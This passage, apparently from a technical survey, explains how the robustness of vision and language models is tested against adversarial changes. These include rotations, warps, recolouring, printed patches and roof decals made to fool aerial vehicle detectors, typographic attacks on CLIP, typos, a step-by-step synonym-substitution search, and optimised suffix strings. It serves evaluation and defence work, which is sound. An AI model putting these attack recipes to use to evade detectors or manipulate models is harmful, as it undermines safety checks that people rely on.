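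Defenders can also train the encoder alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, trained a CLIP encoder on attacked images and put it into the vision-language model LLaVA without retraining the rest. They report better results than earlier defences at a perturbation budget of 2/255. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, complete replacement was more than four times as common at 4/255 as at 2/255, so a defence tested at 2/255 needs a new test at 4/255.

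### Why a certificate covers only its own norm

A proof of robustness starts with a choice of norm and covers only changes within a set distance under that norm. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise, which spreads equally in all directions, so the radius it certifies is a straight-line (L2) distance. Formal verification for an L∞ budget lets all pixels vary at once, each by up to ε in either direction, and calculates which outputs are possible.

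Some protection does carry over from one norm to another, but usually very little. For an input with m numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\ \le\ \|\delta\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt{m}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

For an input with m values, an L2 certificate with radius r covers every L∞ change up to r/√m. For r = 0.5, that is about 2.3/255 on a CIFAR10 photograph. On a 224 × 224 colour image it is about 0.33/255, which is less than the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel value. Conversely, an L∞ certificate for 8/255 guarantees protection only up to an L2 size of 0.031, because an L2 attacker can put the whole change into one value.

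RobustBench includes one model with a certificate for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR10. The proof covers 32.24% of the test images, and the model still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and its score under attack is 41 points below that of the best uncertified network. A certificate's reliability also depends on the software that checks it. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

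## Testing with movement, colour, patches and physical objects

A norm-bounded test leaves out many changes that people barely notice. Suppose a CIFAR10 photograph shows a dark pole, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, against a plain bright sky, and the pole and sky differ by 0.5 in each colour. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels turn from dark to bright and another 20 turn from bright to dark. Each pixel has three colour values, so 120 values change by 0.5:

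$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{120\times 0.5^2}\approx 5.5,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=0.5.$$

The shift is 11 times the usual CIFAR10 budget in L2 (0.5) and 16 times the usual budget in L∞ (8/255, or about 0.03), though a person would hardly see a difference. Raising either budget enough to allow the shift would also allow erasing the pole altogether, because the erasure also changes 120 values by 0.5.

To include such changes, testers have to describe them in other terms, such as an angle, a displacement, a colour or an area of the picture.

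### Rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, described each change with three numbers: an angle θ and a shift (δu, δv). A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\delta u\\ \delta v\end{pmatrix}.$$

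They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR10. Combining 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts gives only 775 versions of an image, so a tester can try them all. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks under several kinds of search.

| Search | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.62% | 75.96% |
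| One random change | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Every version on the grid | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Gradient search (PGD) did about as badly as a single random guess, because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shift vary, and the search gets stuck on low peaks. A tester who relied on PGD here would report a robust accuracy of about 63% for a CIFAR10 network whose true figure is below 3%. The grid seems dense enough, since *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tried 7,500 versions per image and found only slightly lower accuracy.

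Rotating or shifting a picture can also push part of the object out of the frame. To keep the whole picture in the frame, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded the images with a black margin and trained new networks on them. Accuracy on the grid was still only 6.55% on CIFAR10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

A failure here shows that the network depends on objects being in their usual position. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised the CIFAR10 score on the grid to 58.90%, but the ImageNet score only to 32.90%. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image raised the scores further, to 69.17% on CIFAR10 and 52.76% on ImageNet. Training against pixel changes did not make an MNIST network robust to movement; it scored 1.20% on the grid, while an ordinary network scored 26.02%.

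### Elastic warping

In an elastic warp, every pixel has its own displacement, and neighbouring pixels move by similar amounts. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, search for a flow field w, which assigns a displacement w_p to each pixel p:

$$\min_{w}\ L_{\text{adv}}(x,w)+\tau\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\|w_p-w_q\|_2 .$$

L_adv is low when the model gives the label the attacker wants. The sum penalises differences between each pixel's displacement and those of its neighbours N(p), and τ sets the weight of this penalty. Moving the whole picture adds no penalty, because all the displacements are equal. A displacement can be a fraction of a pixel, so the software takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. The result changes smoothly with w, so the attacker can use gradients to choose w.

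People found the warped images nearly as realistic as the originals. In a study of 93 people, about five judged each pair of images. They saw the warped image and its original side by side for two seconds, then said which looked more realistic. They chose the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. This doesn't quite settle whether the correct answer stayed the same, since a warped 4 could look like a realistic 9.

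On MNIST networks trained against pixel changes, the warps succeeded 28% to 50% of the time, while two pixel attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The warps were penalised for roughness but had no fixed limit on their size, so the comparison is loose. On CIFAR10, blurring the warped images before classifying them restored accuracy to about 50%, but when Xiao and colleagues included the blur in the attack, it succeeded nearly every time.

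Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, set a proper limit on the warp. The attacker chooses a displacement of up to ε in each direction for every pixel, and a Gaussian filter then smooths the whole field. The researchers used twice as many steps as for their pixel attacks and were still not confident that the search had found the worst warps. Passing this test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than passing the rotation grid test.

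A failure on an image whose pixels have been moved suggests that the model relies on fine local detail. Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements near the edges of objects. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that flow-based attacks tended to rearrange pixels within a few small regions without changing the overall shape.

### Colour, texture and JPEG patterns

The simplest colour tests apply the same adjustment, such as a change of hue or brightness, across the whole picture. The adjustment has one or two parameters, so a grid search works well.

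*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) gave the attacker more freedom. The attack keeps the lightness of each photograph and uses a neural network to recolour it, guided by colour samples at certain points. It adjusts the samples and their positions until the classifier returns the attacker's chosen wrong label. To keep the picture natural, it takes the starting samples from parts of the original whose colour is predictable, such as a road, which is nearly always grey, rather than an umbrella, which could be any colour. The attack reached its chosen label more than 99% of the time on three ImageNet networks.

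A cruder version changed the colouring network itself, which gave less natural colours but more informative failures. When it turned a grey road blue, the classifier labelled the picture a tench, a kind of fish, although a car was still plainly visible. Photographs of tench often contain blue water. The colours an attack produces can show which ones the model associates with a label. The tester first needs to check that colour isn't part of the correct answer, as it would be for ripe fruit or traffic lights.

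To change an image's texture, Bhattad and colleagues copied texture statistics, which describe the visual features that tend to occur together, from a real photograph of the target class. Ideally, this photograph was one that a network already represented similarly to the original image. The attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. Adding more texture made it more successful but also easier to see, and an image with enough of another object's texture may no longer have a clear label.

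An attacker can also work in the space that JPEG compression uses. JPEG describes each small block of an image as a mixture of wave patterns, from smooth gradients to fine stripes. Kang and colleagues limited the change to the strength of each pattern:

$$\|\mathrm{JPEG}(x)-\mathrm{JPEG}(x')\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

Researchers ran PGD on the pattern strengths and converted the result back to pixels. Changing one strength alters a whole block in a regular way, so this tests for weaknesses to ripples and stripes that an attacker who can change only a few pixels couldn't make.

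An ε in this space can't be compared with an ε in pixels or a displacement. Kang and colleagues advise testing each type of perturbation over a range of budgets. The range should start where a model trained against the attack is about as accurate as an ordinary one, and end where accuracy falls substantially even with such training or the images start to confuse people.

### Certifying changes with few parameters

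Whole-pixel translations are easy to certify. If a picture may move up to 3 pixels in each direction, it has 7 × 7 = 49 versions, and running the model on all of them proves whether it classifies every version correctly. Rotation angles are continuous, so even after testing a million of them, the model could fail at an angle in between.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, close the gaps by adding a layer in front of the network. It takes the parameters of the change as its input and produces the altered image. For a brightness change b and a contrast change c, a pixel value x becomes

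$$x'=\min(\max(z,0),1)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1),\qquad z=(1+c)x+b,$$

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z = 1.4, for example, the result is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1, the brightest value allowed. Many neural networks are built from ReLU operations, so existing verification software can treat the new layer as part of the network. It then has to consider only two varying inputs, where a CIFAR10 image has 3,072.

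For hue, measured in degrees around the colour wheel, one CIFAR10 network had an average certified range of about 2.8° when the software converted the hue change into a separate range for each pixel. Adding the extra layer and splitting the range into smaller intervals raised this to about 108°. A grid attack needed about 118° on average to succeed, so the certified range could not have been much larger.

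Rotation is harder, because a pixel's value can change abruptly as the angle changes. The software bounds these changes with straight lines, and any proof it finds also covers every blend of the rotated images. A blend of two very different rotations may look like another object, in which case the proof fails. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore split the range of angles into intervals of half a degree, and each of those into 100 parts. This raised the same CIFAR10 network's certified angle from 0.008° to 10.65°, but the grid attack needed 30.81° to succeed. For a network that classifies traffic signs, the certified angle was 31.53° and the attack needed 33.43°.

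These were small networks, and the CIFAR10 ones classified only 60% to 70% of ordinary test images correctly. The rotations also differed. Mohapatra and colleagues extended the edge of the picture to fill the empty corners, while Engstrom and colleagues left them black, so a certificate for one version doesn't cover the other.

Elastic warps have too many parameters for this shortcut. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) instead limits both the size of the displacements and how sharply they vary between neighbouring pixels. The smoothness limit rules out many warps, which makes it possible to prove robustness to larger displacements.

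### Patches

A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but only in a small area. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used one to compare vision transformers with convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each square influences the others. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and larger regions later. Earlier studies had found transformers more robust to small pixel changes.

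For transformers, the attack picked the square with the most influence on the others and repainted it to cause an error and increase the model's attention to that square. For convolutional networks, it picked the square to which the output was most sensitive. On 2,500 ImageNet photographs, repainting one of 196 squares, about 0.5% of the picture, reduced the accuracy of the transformer DeiT-S to 6.25% and that of the convolutional network ResNet-50 to 24.00%. Repainting two squares reduced the accuracies to 0.20% and 6.65%.

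The ranking depended on how strong and how concentrated the change was.

| Allowed change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One square, each value by up to 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| One square, each value by up to 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| One square, no limit | 6.25% | 24.00% |
| 0.5% of pixels, all in one square | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| 0.5% of pixels, anywhere in the image | 3.57% | 0.16% |

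The attacks in the last two rows can change the same number of pixels, but the transformer does worse when those pixels are grouped together and the convolutional network does worse when they are spread out. The attack on grouped pixels repainted a different square for each photograph, directly in the image file, so these results are weak evidence of how a printed sticker would affect either model.

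### Surviving the printer and the camera

A printed patch has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Attackers usually design for this with expectation over transformation, which looks for the patch P with the lowest average loss over many simulated conditions:

$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[L_{\text{adv}}\big((1-m_t)\odot x+m_t\odot t(P)\big)\Big].$$

Here x is a photograph, and t is a random choice of position, angle, size and lighting. The mask m_t is 1 where the patch lands and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. At each step, the software pastes the transformed patch into several photographs, calculates how each colour in the patch affects the loss, and adjusts the colours. Extra penalties discourage colours that printers can't reproduce and abrupt colour changes that a camera would blur.

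A patch with a high average success rate may still fail at particular angles, so results broken down by viewing condition are more useful than one overall rate. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that a patch is fixed once someone has put it up, and proposes testing the same patch while varying the camera's path, distance and surroundings.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs to fool models that look for vehicles in drone images. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to learn what their printer could produce, and kept the decal small enough for a flat roof panel. They also worked out how much detail the camera could see. The decal was 2 metres wide and had 256 design cells across. One image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so the number of cells per pixel was

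$$\frac{256\times 0.056}{2.0}\approx 7.2 .$$

The decal was only about 36 pixels wide in the image, and the camera averaged away any detail finer than a pixel. An attack on the image file could have used that detail.

In simulation, the attack rate was 0.121. A small test with printed decals detected no effect, but its upper confidence bound was 0.133, so the decals may have worked as well as in simulation or not at all. By the 3/n rule, about 60 independent attempts without a success would bring the bound down to 0.05.

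Shrestha and colleagues also compared every decal with a control of the same size. For the models that detect vehicles and draw boxes around them, most of the apparent success came from having any object on the roof, and the designed pattern added at most 0.026 to the rate. Without a control, a tester could mistake the effect of covering part of a car for a weakness to adversarial patterns. Covering even a small area can change a model's output. When Mohapatra and colleagues tried every position for a square covering part of a CIFAR10 image, the certified size averaged only about 3 by 3 pixels.

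A patch that works best in simulation may not work best outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres with strips laid on the ground around the car. The strips worked best in digital images, where they lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.51% on average, but the roof patch worked best in real aerial images. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible. Simulating weather while designing the patches did not necessarily help.

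### Words inside a picture

If someone photographs a cat in a basket with a note reading "dog" stuck to it, and a vision-language model reports a dog, the model has relied on the note instead of the animal. CLIP is especially vulnerable because it classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog", and a word written in the picture can make it match the wrong text. According to *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), the weakness carries over to larger models that use CLIP as their image encoder.

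These typographic attacks need no search if the tester uses a fixed wrong word, but trying several words, sizes and positions will find more errors. A blank note of the same size is a useful control, since it hides just as much of the picture. If the model is right with the blank note but answers with the written word when the note has one, the word caused the error. The question has to be about the object, because "a note that says dog" is a good answer to a question about what is in the picture.

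The standard sets of real photographs are small. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) lists two sets of photographs of everyday objects with sticky notes, one with 171 images and the other with 110. A third set, RTA-100, has 1,000 images in 100 categories, but some of the images are synthetic.

*Dyslexify* (2025) traced the problem to certain attention heads, small components in the later layers of CLIP that pass on information about text. Switching them off improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on ImageNet pictures with misleading words and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. This suits a model that classifies skin lesions, one of the uses tested in the paper, but not one that has to read road signs.

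### Generated images

Image generators let a tester change features of an image that no simple formula describes. In *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021) start from a real photograph and find its latent code, a list of numbers from which a generator can approximately rebuild it. Moving the code in certain directions changes the lighting, the background or the way a face is turned. The tester can limit how far the code moves and search within that limit using PGD, though the rebuilt picture may differ from the original even before the attack begins.

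Other tests don't start from a photograph. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for each of ten kinds of animal and used an image generator to make pictures from them. They then kept and recombined the prompts whose pictures most often fooled a classifier. After eight rounds, the prompts described scenes such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", and more than 84% of the resulting pictures fooled the classifier.

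A picture generated from a prompt has no original image, so testers can't limit its distance from one or reuse an existing label. They know only what the prompt described, and generators don't always draw it. Jia and colleagues used a similarity score from CLIP to favour pictures that still matched the animal's name. Human checks would be better, especially when CLIP is one of the models being tested. Robust accuracy also doesn't apply in its usual form, so testers report the share of valid pictures that the model gets wrong. That share depends on how hard they searched for difficult prompts, so it doesn't estimate how often the model fails on foggy days.

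### The 2026 audit of natural variation

Jia and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on these generated animals, on pictures with misleading words, and on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 networks consistently got wrong, although people get about 90% of them right. The models included standard CLIP and six versions of "robust CLIP", which other researchers had made by training CLIP further on images with small adversarial pixel changes.

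Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, worse than standard CLIP on both. A general loss of ability probably doesn't explain this, because the two models were about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Jia and colleagues conclude that training against synthetic pixel changes doesn't carry over to natural variation and can make a model more vulnerable to it. The evidence supports this only for the versions they tested.

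Standard CLIP did poorly on the generated animals, with an accuracy of 38.25%. SigLIP2, a newer family of image encoders, did best in nearly all the tests. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may be the reason, though they didn't test this by training models on different data.

They also looked for the causes inside CLIP. On pictures with misleading words, some attention heads responded strongly to the text, and switching off a single one could change accuracy by more than 15%, which agrees with the findings in *Dyslexify*. On ImageNet-A and the generated animals, no heads stood out in this way, so a repair that stops CLIP from reading misleading words probably won't help it recognise a dog in fog.

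## Testing with edits to characters, words and tokens

The smallest possible edit to a text changes one whole character, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in small steps as with images. But a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient still shows which changes to those numbers would raise the loss. The changed numbers almost never match a real token, so the attacker tries real tokens whose embeddings lie in roughly the right direction.

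Trying every possible edit isn't practical. The language model Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so in a text of 60 tokens there are about 7.7 million ways to replace one token and about 29 trillion ways to replace two.

### How a typo changes the tokens

A tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, usually has a single token for a common word and builds rarer words from pieces. If "melted" is in its vocabulary and "meltde" isn't, it might split "the ice melted" into "the", "ice" and "melted", but "the ice meltde" into "the", "ice", "melt" and "de". An edit that a person sees as two swapped letters gives the model a longer sequence, with two other tokens in place of a familiar one.

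The damage depends partly on the tokeniser. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that those that use whole words tend to be more vulnerable to typos. Tokenisers that use smaller pieces split a misspelled word in much the same way as the correct spelling.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a school maths problem that typos lengthened from 48 tokens to 63. With the typos, the model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number copied from the problem.

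### Typing errors and inserted symbols

The simplest character edits imitate typing errors. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) lists four: deleting a character, repeating one, inserting one, and replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. Other edits are nearly invisible to people but change the tokens the model receives. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a catalogue of 68 text edits that includes look-alike letters from other alphabets and characters with no width.

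Zhu and colleagues changed one character in 10% of the words, either by hitting a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. The tasks were reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning, text completion and school maths. They tested the open models on 1,000 questions per task, with three random seeds, and the GPT models on 100 per task. The table gives average accuracy over the four tasks.

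| Model | Unaltered | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

Fillers such as "um" and "you know" also lengthen the prompt, but they changed the open models' averages by less than one percentage point, so extra length can't explain the losses from typos.

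The open models' scores fell most on maths, but partly because some swaps changed the problem. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84 and so a different correct answer. Among 237 maths answers that four open models had got right, 77% became wrong when a swap changed a number and 33% when it didn't. Zhu and colleagues count both as failures, but a model may have correctly solved the problem with the changed number, so the 33% is better evidence of a real weakness.

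*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) avoids this problem by changing only letters. It also adds typos only to the problem statement, not to system prompts or answer-format markers. In programming tasks, only the written description gets typos, so they can't break the code.

Wrong-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with reasoning on and 9.3 with it off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. That may be right, but 100 questions per task is a small sample. With reasoning off, the same model scored three points higher on text completion after letters were swapped, probably by chance.

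Zhu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the open models. Among 4,160 answers that were right on unaltered text, the amount of word-splitting predicted errors better than the number of added tokens. The kind of piece that words are split into seems to matter too. In a test on Llama-3.3-70B, errors typical of scanned documents split more words than swaps did but reduced accuracy less. Maths accuracy was 95% on unaltered text, 91% after scanning errors and 79% after swaps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen the pieces left by scanning errors. Swapped digits may also explain part of the difference.

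Another experiment copied information from the unaltered text into a model while it processed the misspelled version. Restoring only the attention pattern, which sets how much each token influences the others, made three of four models worse. Restoring both the attention pattern and the original embeddings recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four. Attending to the right position evidently doesn't help much if the token there is wrong.

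Correcting typos in the prompt before the model answers was an unreliable defence. On the reading task, a spellchecker recovered 30% of the loss from wrong keys but increased the loss from swapped letters, because it replaced some misspellings with the wrong word. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to repair its own prompt lowered its reading accuracy from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote passages that the questions were about. A tester should therefore attack the whole system, including any spellchecker.

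### How a search for synonyms works

Word-substitution attacks usually work on one word at a time. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The service was slow but the food was wonderful" a 92% probability of being positive. A typical search runs as follows:

1. **Rank the words by importance.** Remove each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls:

$$I_i=p_y(x)-p_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

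where x is the text, y is its correct label, and x with subscript ∖i is the text without word i. If removing "wonderful" lowers the probability to 35%, its importance is 0.57. This step takes nine queries, one per word.

2. **Propose replacements.** Take the most important word and find candidates in a thesaurus, among similar word vectors, or with a language model. For "wonderful", these might include "marvellous", "superb" and "awful".

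3. **Filter them.** Discard candidates with the wrong part of speech or a different meaning. The filter should catch "awful", but loose filters let through many invalid substitutions, as the earlier checks with human raters showed.

4. **Query the model again.** Try each remaining candidate and keep the one that lowers the probability most. If "superb" brings it down to 70%, keep "superb" and go on to the next most important word.

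5. **Stop** when the label changes, the words run out or the query budget is used up.

This is a greedy search, because it keeps the best option at each step and never goes back. With ten candidates for each of five words, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible texts, counting the original words, but the search tries only 50 of them after the ranking. It can miss two substitutions that work only together. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step, which finds more of these combinations but takes more queries.

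A chatbot may return only text, without the probabilities a tester would use to rank words. The tester can instead ask each version of the input several times and count correct answers, but this is slower and gives a noisier ranking.

Even edits meant to be harmless can change a text's meaning. Tran used a language model to judge whether the meaning stayed the same in 313 pairs of original and altered texts. The model classified the meaning as unchanged for all of the formatting edits, 74% of the word-level edits (which also include typos and dropped words), and 15% of the edits intended to change the content.

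Average accuracy can hide the effect of these edits. When Tran replaced words with ones people often confuse with them, accuracy hardly changed, but around 50 of each model's answers did. If 25 answers become wrong and 25 become right, average accuracy stays the same, but robust accuracy falls because it counts only questions the model answers correctly both before and after the edit. Testers should report how many answers became wrong and how many became right.

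### Strings added to a prompt

An attacker can also leave the original text intact and add tokens before or after it, as with the universal triggers and GCG strings described earlier. In both, a program optimises the tokens to make a chosen output more likely. The tester should limit the string's length and specify where it can appear. Many of these strings look like gibberish, so some defences try to filter them out.

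The correct answer normally stays the same if the string adds no relevant information and isn't an instruction. Tran therefore excludes hidden instructions from robustness tests, though the catalogue includes them for security testing.

To find out whether the particular optimised tokens matter, a tester can compare them with the same number of random tokens in the same position. Comparing them only with the unaltered prompt isn't enough, because adding any text might cause failures. Fillers did almost no harm in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but Tran describes extra quotation marks, spaces and line breaks around a prompt as the most disruptive family of edits. If random tokens cause nearly as many failures as the optimised string, the model is sensitive to added text in general. If only the optimised string causes failures, the model's output depends on particular tokens that should have no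 bearing on the task.

### Six edits on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of edit to 300 Wikipedia passages. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2.

| Edit | Change in output, 5% rate | Change in output, 30% rate | Loss, 5% rate | Loss, 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
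| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Neighbouring keys | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

The change in output is 0 if the model continues the altered and unaltered passages identically and 1 if the continuations have nothing in common. The loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, was 3.92 on unaltered text.

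Character edits changed the output most, but the edit rates aren't comparable. Changing 5% of characters at random alters about 23% of five-letter words (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23), and changing 30% alters about 83%. A synonym test at 5% changes at most one word in 20. A tester could compare the levels more fairly by altering the same number of words in each.

The ranking also depends on the measure. At 30%, random tokens gave the highest loss, although random characters changed the output more. When the rate for characters rose from 30% to 50%, the output changed more, but the loss fell from 7.21 to 6.73. Neither measure counts mistakes, because a continuation of a Wikipedia passage has no single correct answer.

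Chan and colleagues also compared GPT-2's internal activations on the original and perturbed texts, layer by layer. Activations differed most from the originals after character edits and typos, and stayed fairly similar after shuffling. However, when a typo adds tokens, it shifts the position of all later tokens, so the comparison may match activations for different words. Shuffling and random token replacement avoid this problem because they keep the number of tokens the same.

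For changes in output, the two families of models behaved much alike. The difference between their averages was never more than about 0.07.

### Altered task descriptions for code models

In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) altered the written descriptions of programming tasks and ran unit tests on the code that models produced. They conclude that word edits do the most harm. For CodeGen-2B-mono, a model specialised in Python, they report median relative drops on the 164 HumanEval tasks of 4.88% for sentence edits, 12.20% for character edits and 24.08% for word edits.

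The figure for word edits combines edits that follow fixed rules, such as inserting a synonym, with edits from attack tools designed to find damaging changes. The table separates these two groups and adds results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MBPP, a set of 974 tasks.

| Level | CodeGen, fixed rules | CodeGen, attack tools | Llama-3, fixed rules | Llama-3, attack tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 4.9% to 26.8% | 44.8% | 1.0% to 4.8% | 44.0% |
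| Word | 0% to 7.3% | 43.3% to 49.3% | 0.7% to 7.9% | 40.3% to 45.4% |
| Sentence | −1.5% to 14.6% | Not tested | −0.2% to 5.0% | Not tested |

With fixed rules, word edits did no more harm to CodeGen than character edits. The attack tools caused similar drops at both levels. Most of the reported gap between words and characters therefore arises because attack tools produced three of the six word results but only one of the five character results.

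Even the CodeGen drops are doubtful evidence that the attack tools are stronger. After word edits, the model solved 21% to 25% of tasks in both groups, but the reported drops imply that it had solved about 41% of unaltered tasks in the attack-tool group and 25% in the other. The attack tools may therefore look stronger only because the starting score was higher. For Llama-3, the starting score was about 60% in both groups, which makes the comparison fairer.

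On HumanEval, however, the same attack tools lowered Llama-3's score by at most 3.2%. Liu and colleagues checked 381 altered inputs by hand and found that the tools' edits were more aggressive and sometimes damaged the meaning. Some of the MBPP failures may therefore have come from descriptions that no longer explained the task properly.

### Edits to separate parts of a prompt

A long prompt may give the model a role, an instruction, background information, an output format and examples. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) edited each part separately by inserting symbols, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, rewriting sentences or removing the whole part. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on medical questions, translation, password problems and coding.

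The reported attack success rate was 60.4% when symbols were inserted into the instruction, but it was 54.2% in a control group where none of the meaningful parts were altered. A model can fail such prompts without any attack. On a medical question, for example, an attack counts as successful whenever the output lacks the correct answer. The edit to the instruction therefore accounts for only about six percentage points. Similar edits to the role gave slightly lower rates than the control.

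Removing the whole instruction raised the rate to 84.7%, compared with 61.4% in the matching control. This mainly shows that a model can't reliably do a task without being told what the task is.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that edits to meaning do more harm than edits to form. In the instruction, however, synonyms gave a rate of 59.7% and inserted symbols 60.4%. The researchers then kept only the 20% of altered prompts whose perplexity had risen most. This raised the rate for symbols in the instruction to 67.6% and the control rate to 61.2%, so the gap between the two hardly changed. A tester can avoid much of this confusion by attacking only prompts that the model answers correctly when unedited.

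### How far the results extend to current models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are no longer current. The code models that Liu and colleagues tested all have about eight billion parameters or fewer. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these comparisons, but its results come from only 100 questions per task.

Typos can cause errors in stronger models too. Mistral-7B answered 58.8% of unaltered questions correctly and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off answered 90.8%, but wrong keys lowered their accuracy by 11.2 and 9.3 points respectively. Size helps with some edits more than others. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B lost only about one point to wrong keys, but 13 points to swapped letters on maths problems.

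The order of the levels is much less likely to carry over, because it already varied with the model, the dataset and the measure. Tran cites a 2026 study by Romanou and co-authors in which a single kind of edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. A test on one model is therefore a poor guide to how another will perform.

### How the number of tries changes the result

To separate the effect of the type of edit from the effort spent on finding it, Chan and colleagues replaced tokens at random positions in two ways. One method used gradients to pick 50 candidates for each position and kept the most damaging one, while the other inserted a random token at the same position. At a replacement rate of 30%, GPT-2's loss was 11.03 with chosen tokens and 8.52 with random ones. For the larger Qwen2.5 model, the losses were 9.80 and 8.61. Chosen tokens did more damage on all six models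 at both rates tested.

They then varied the number of candidates on GPT-2 while keeping the set of allowed changes the same. The loss was 8.91 with one candidate per position and 11.65 with 100. Each extra candidate added about 0.22 to the loss at first and only 0.01 near the end.

Random edits can also succeed if the attacker repeats them often enough. If input i fails with probability pᵢ on each independent try, the expected share of inputs that fail at least once in k tries is

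$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

The earlier example, in which a 2% success rate grew to 87% after trying 100 typos, assumed that every input was equally vulnerable. If a typo instead succeeds 4% of the time on half the inputs and never on the other half, the success rate on one try is still 2%, but after 100 tries it is only about 49%. A tester therefore has to measure the success rate over many tries, because it can't be calculated from the average for one.

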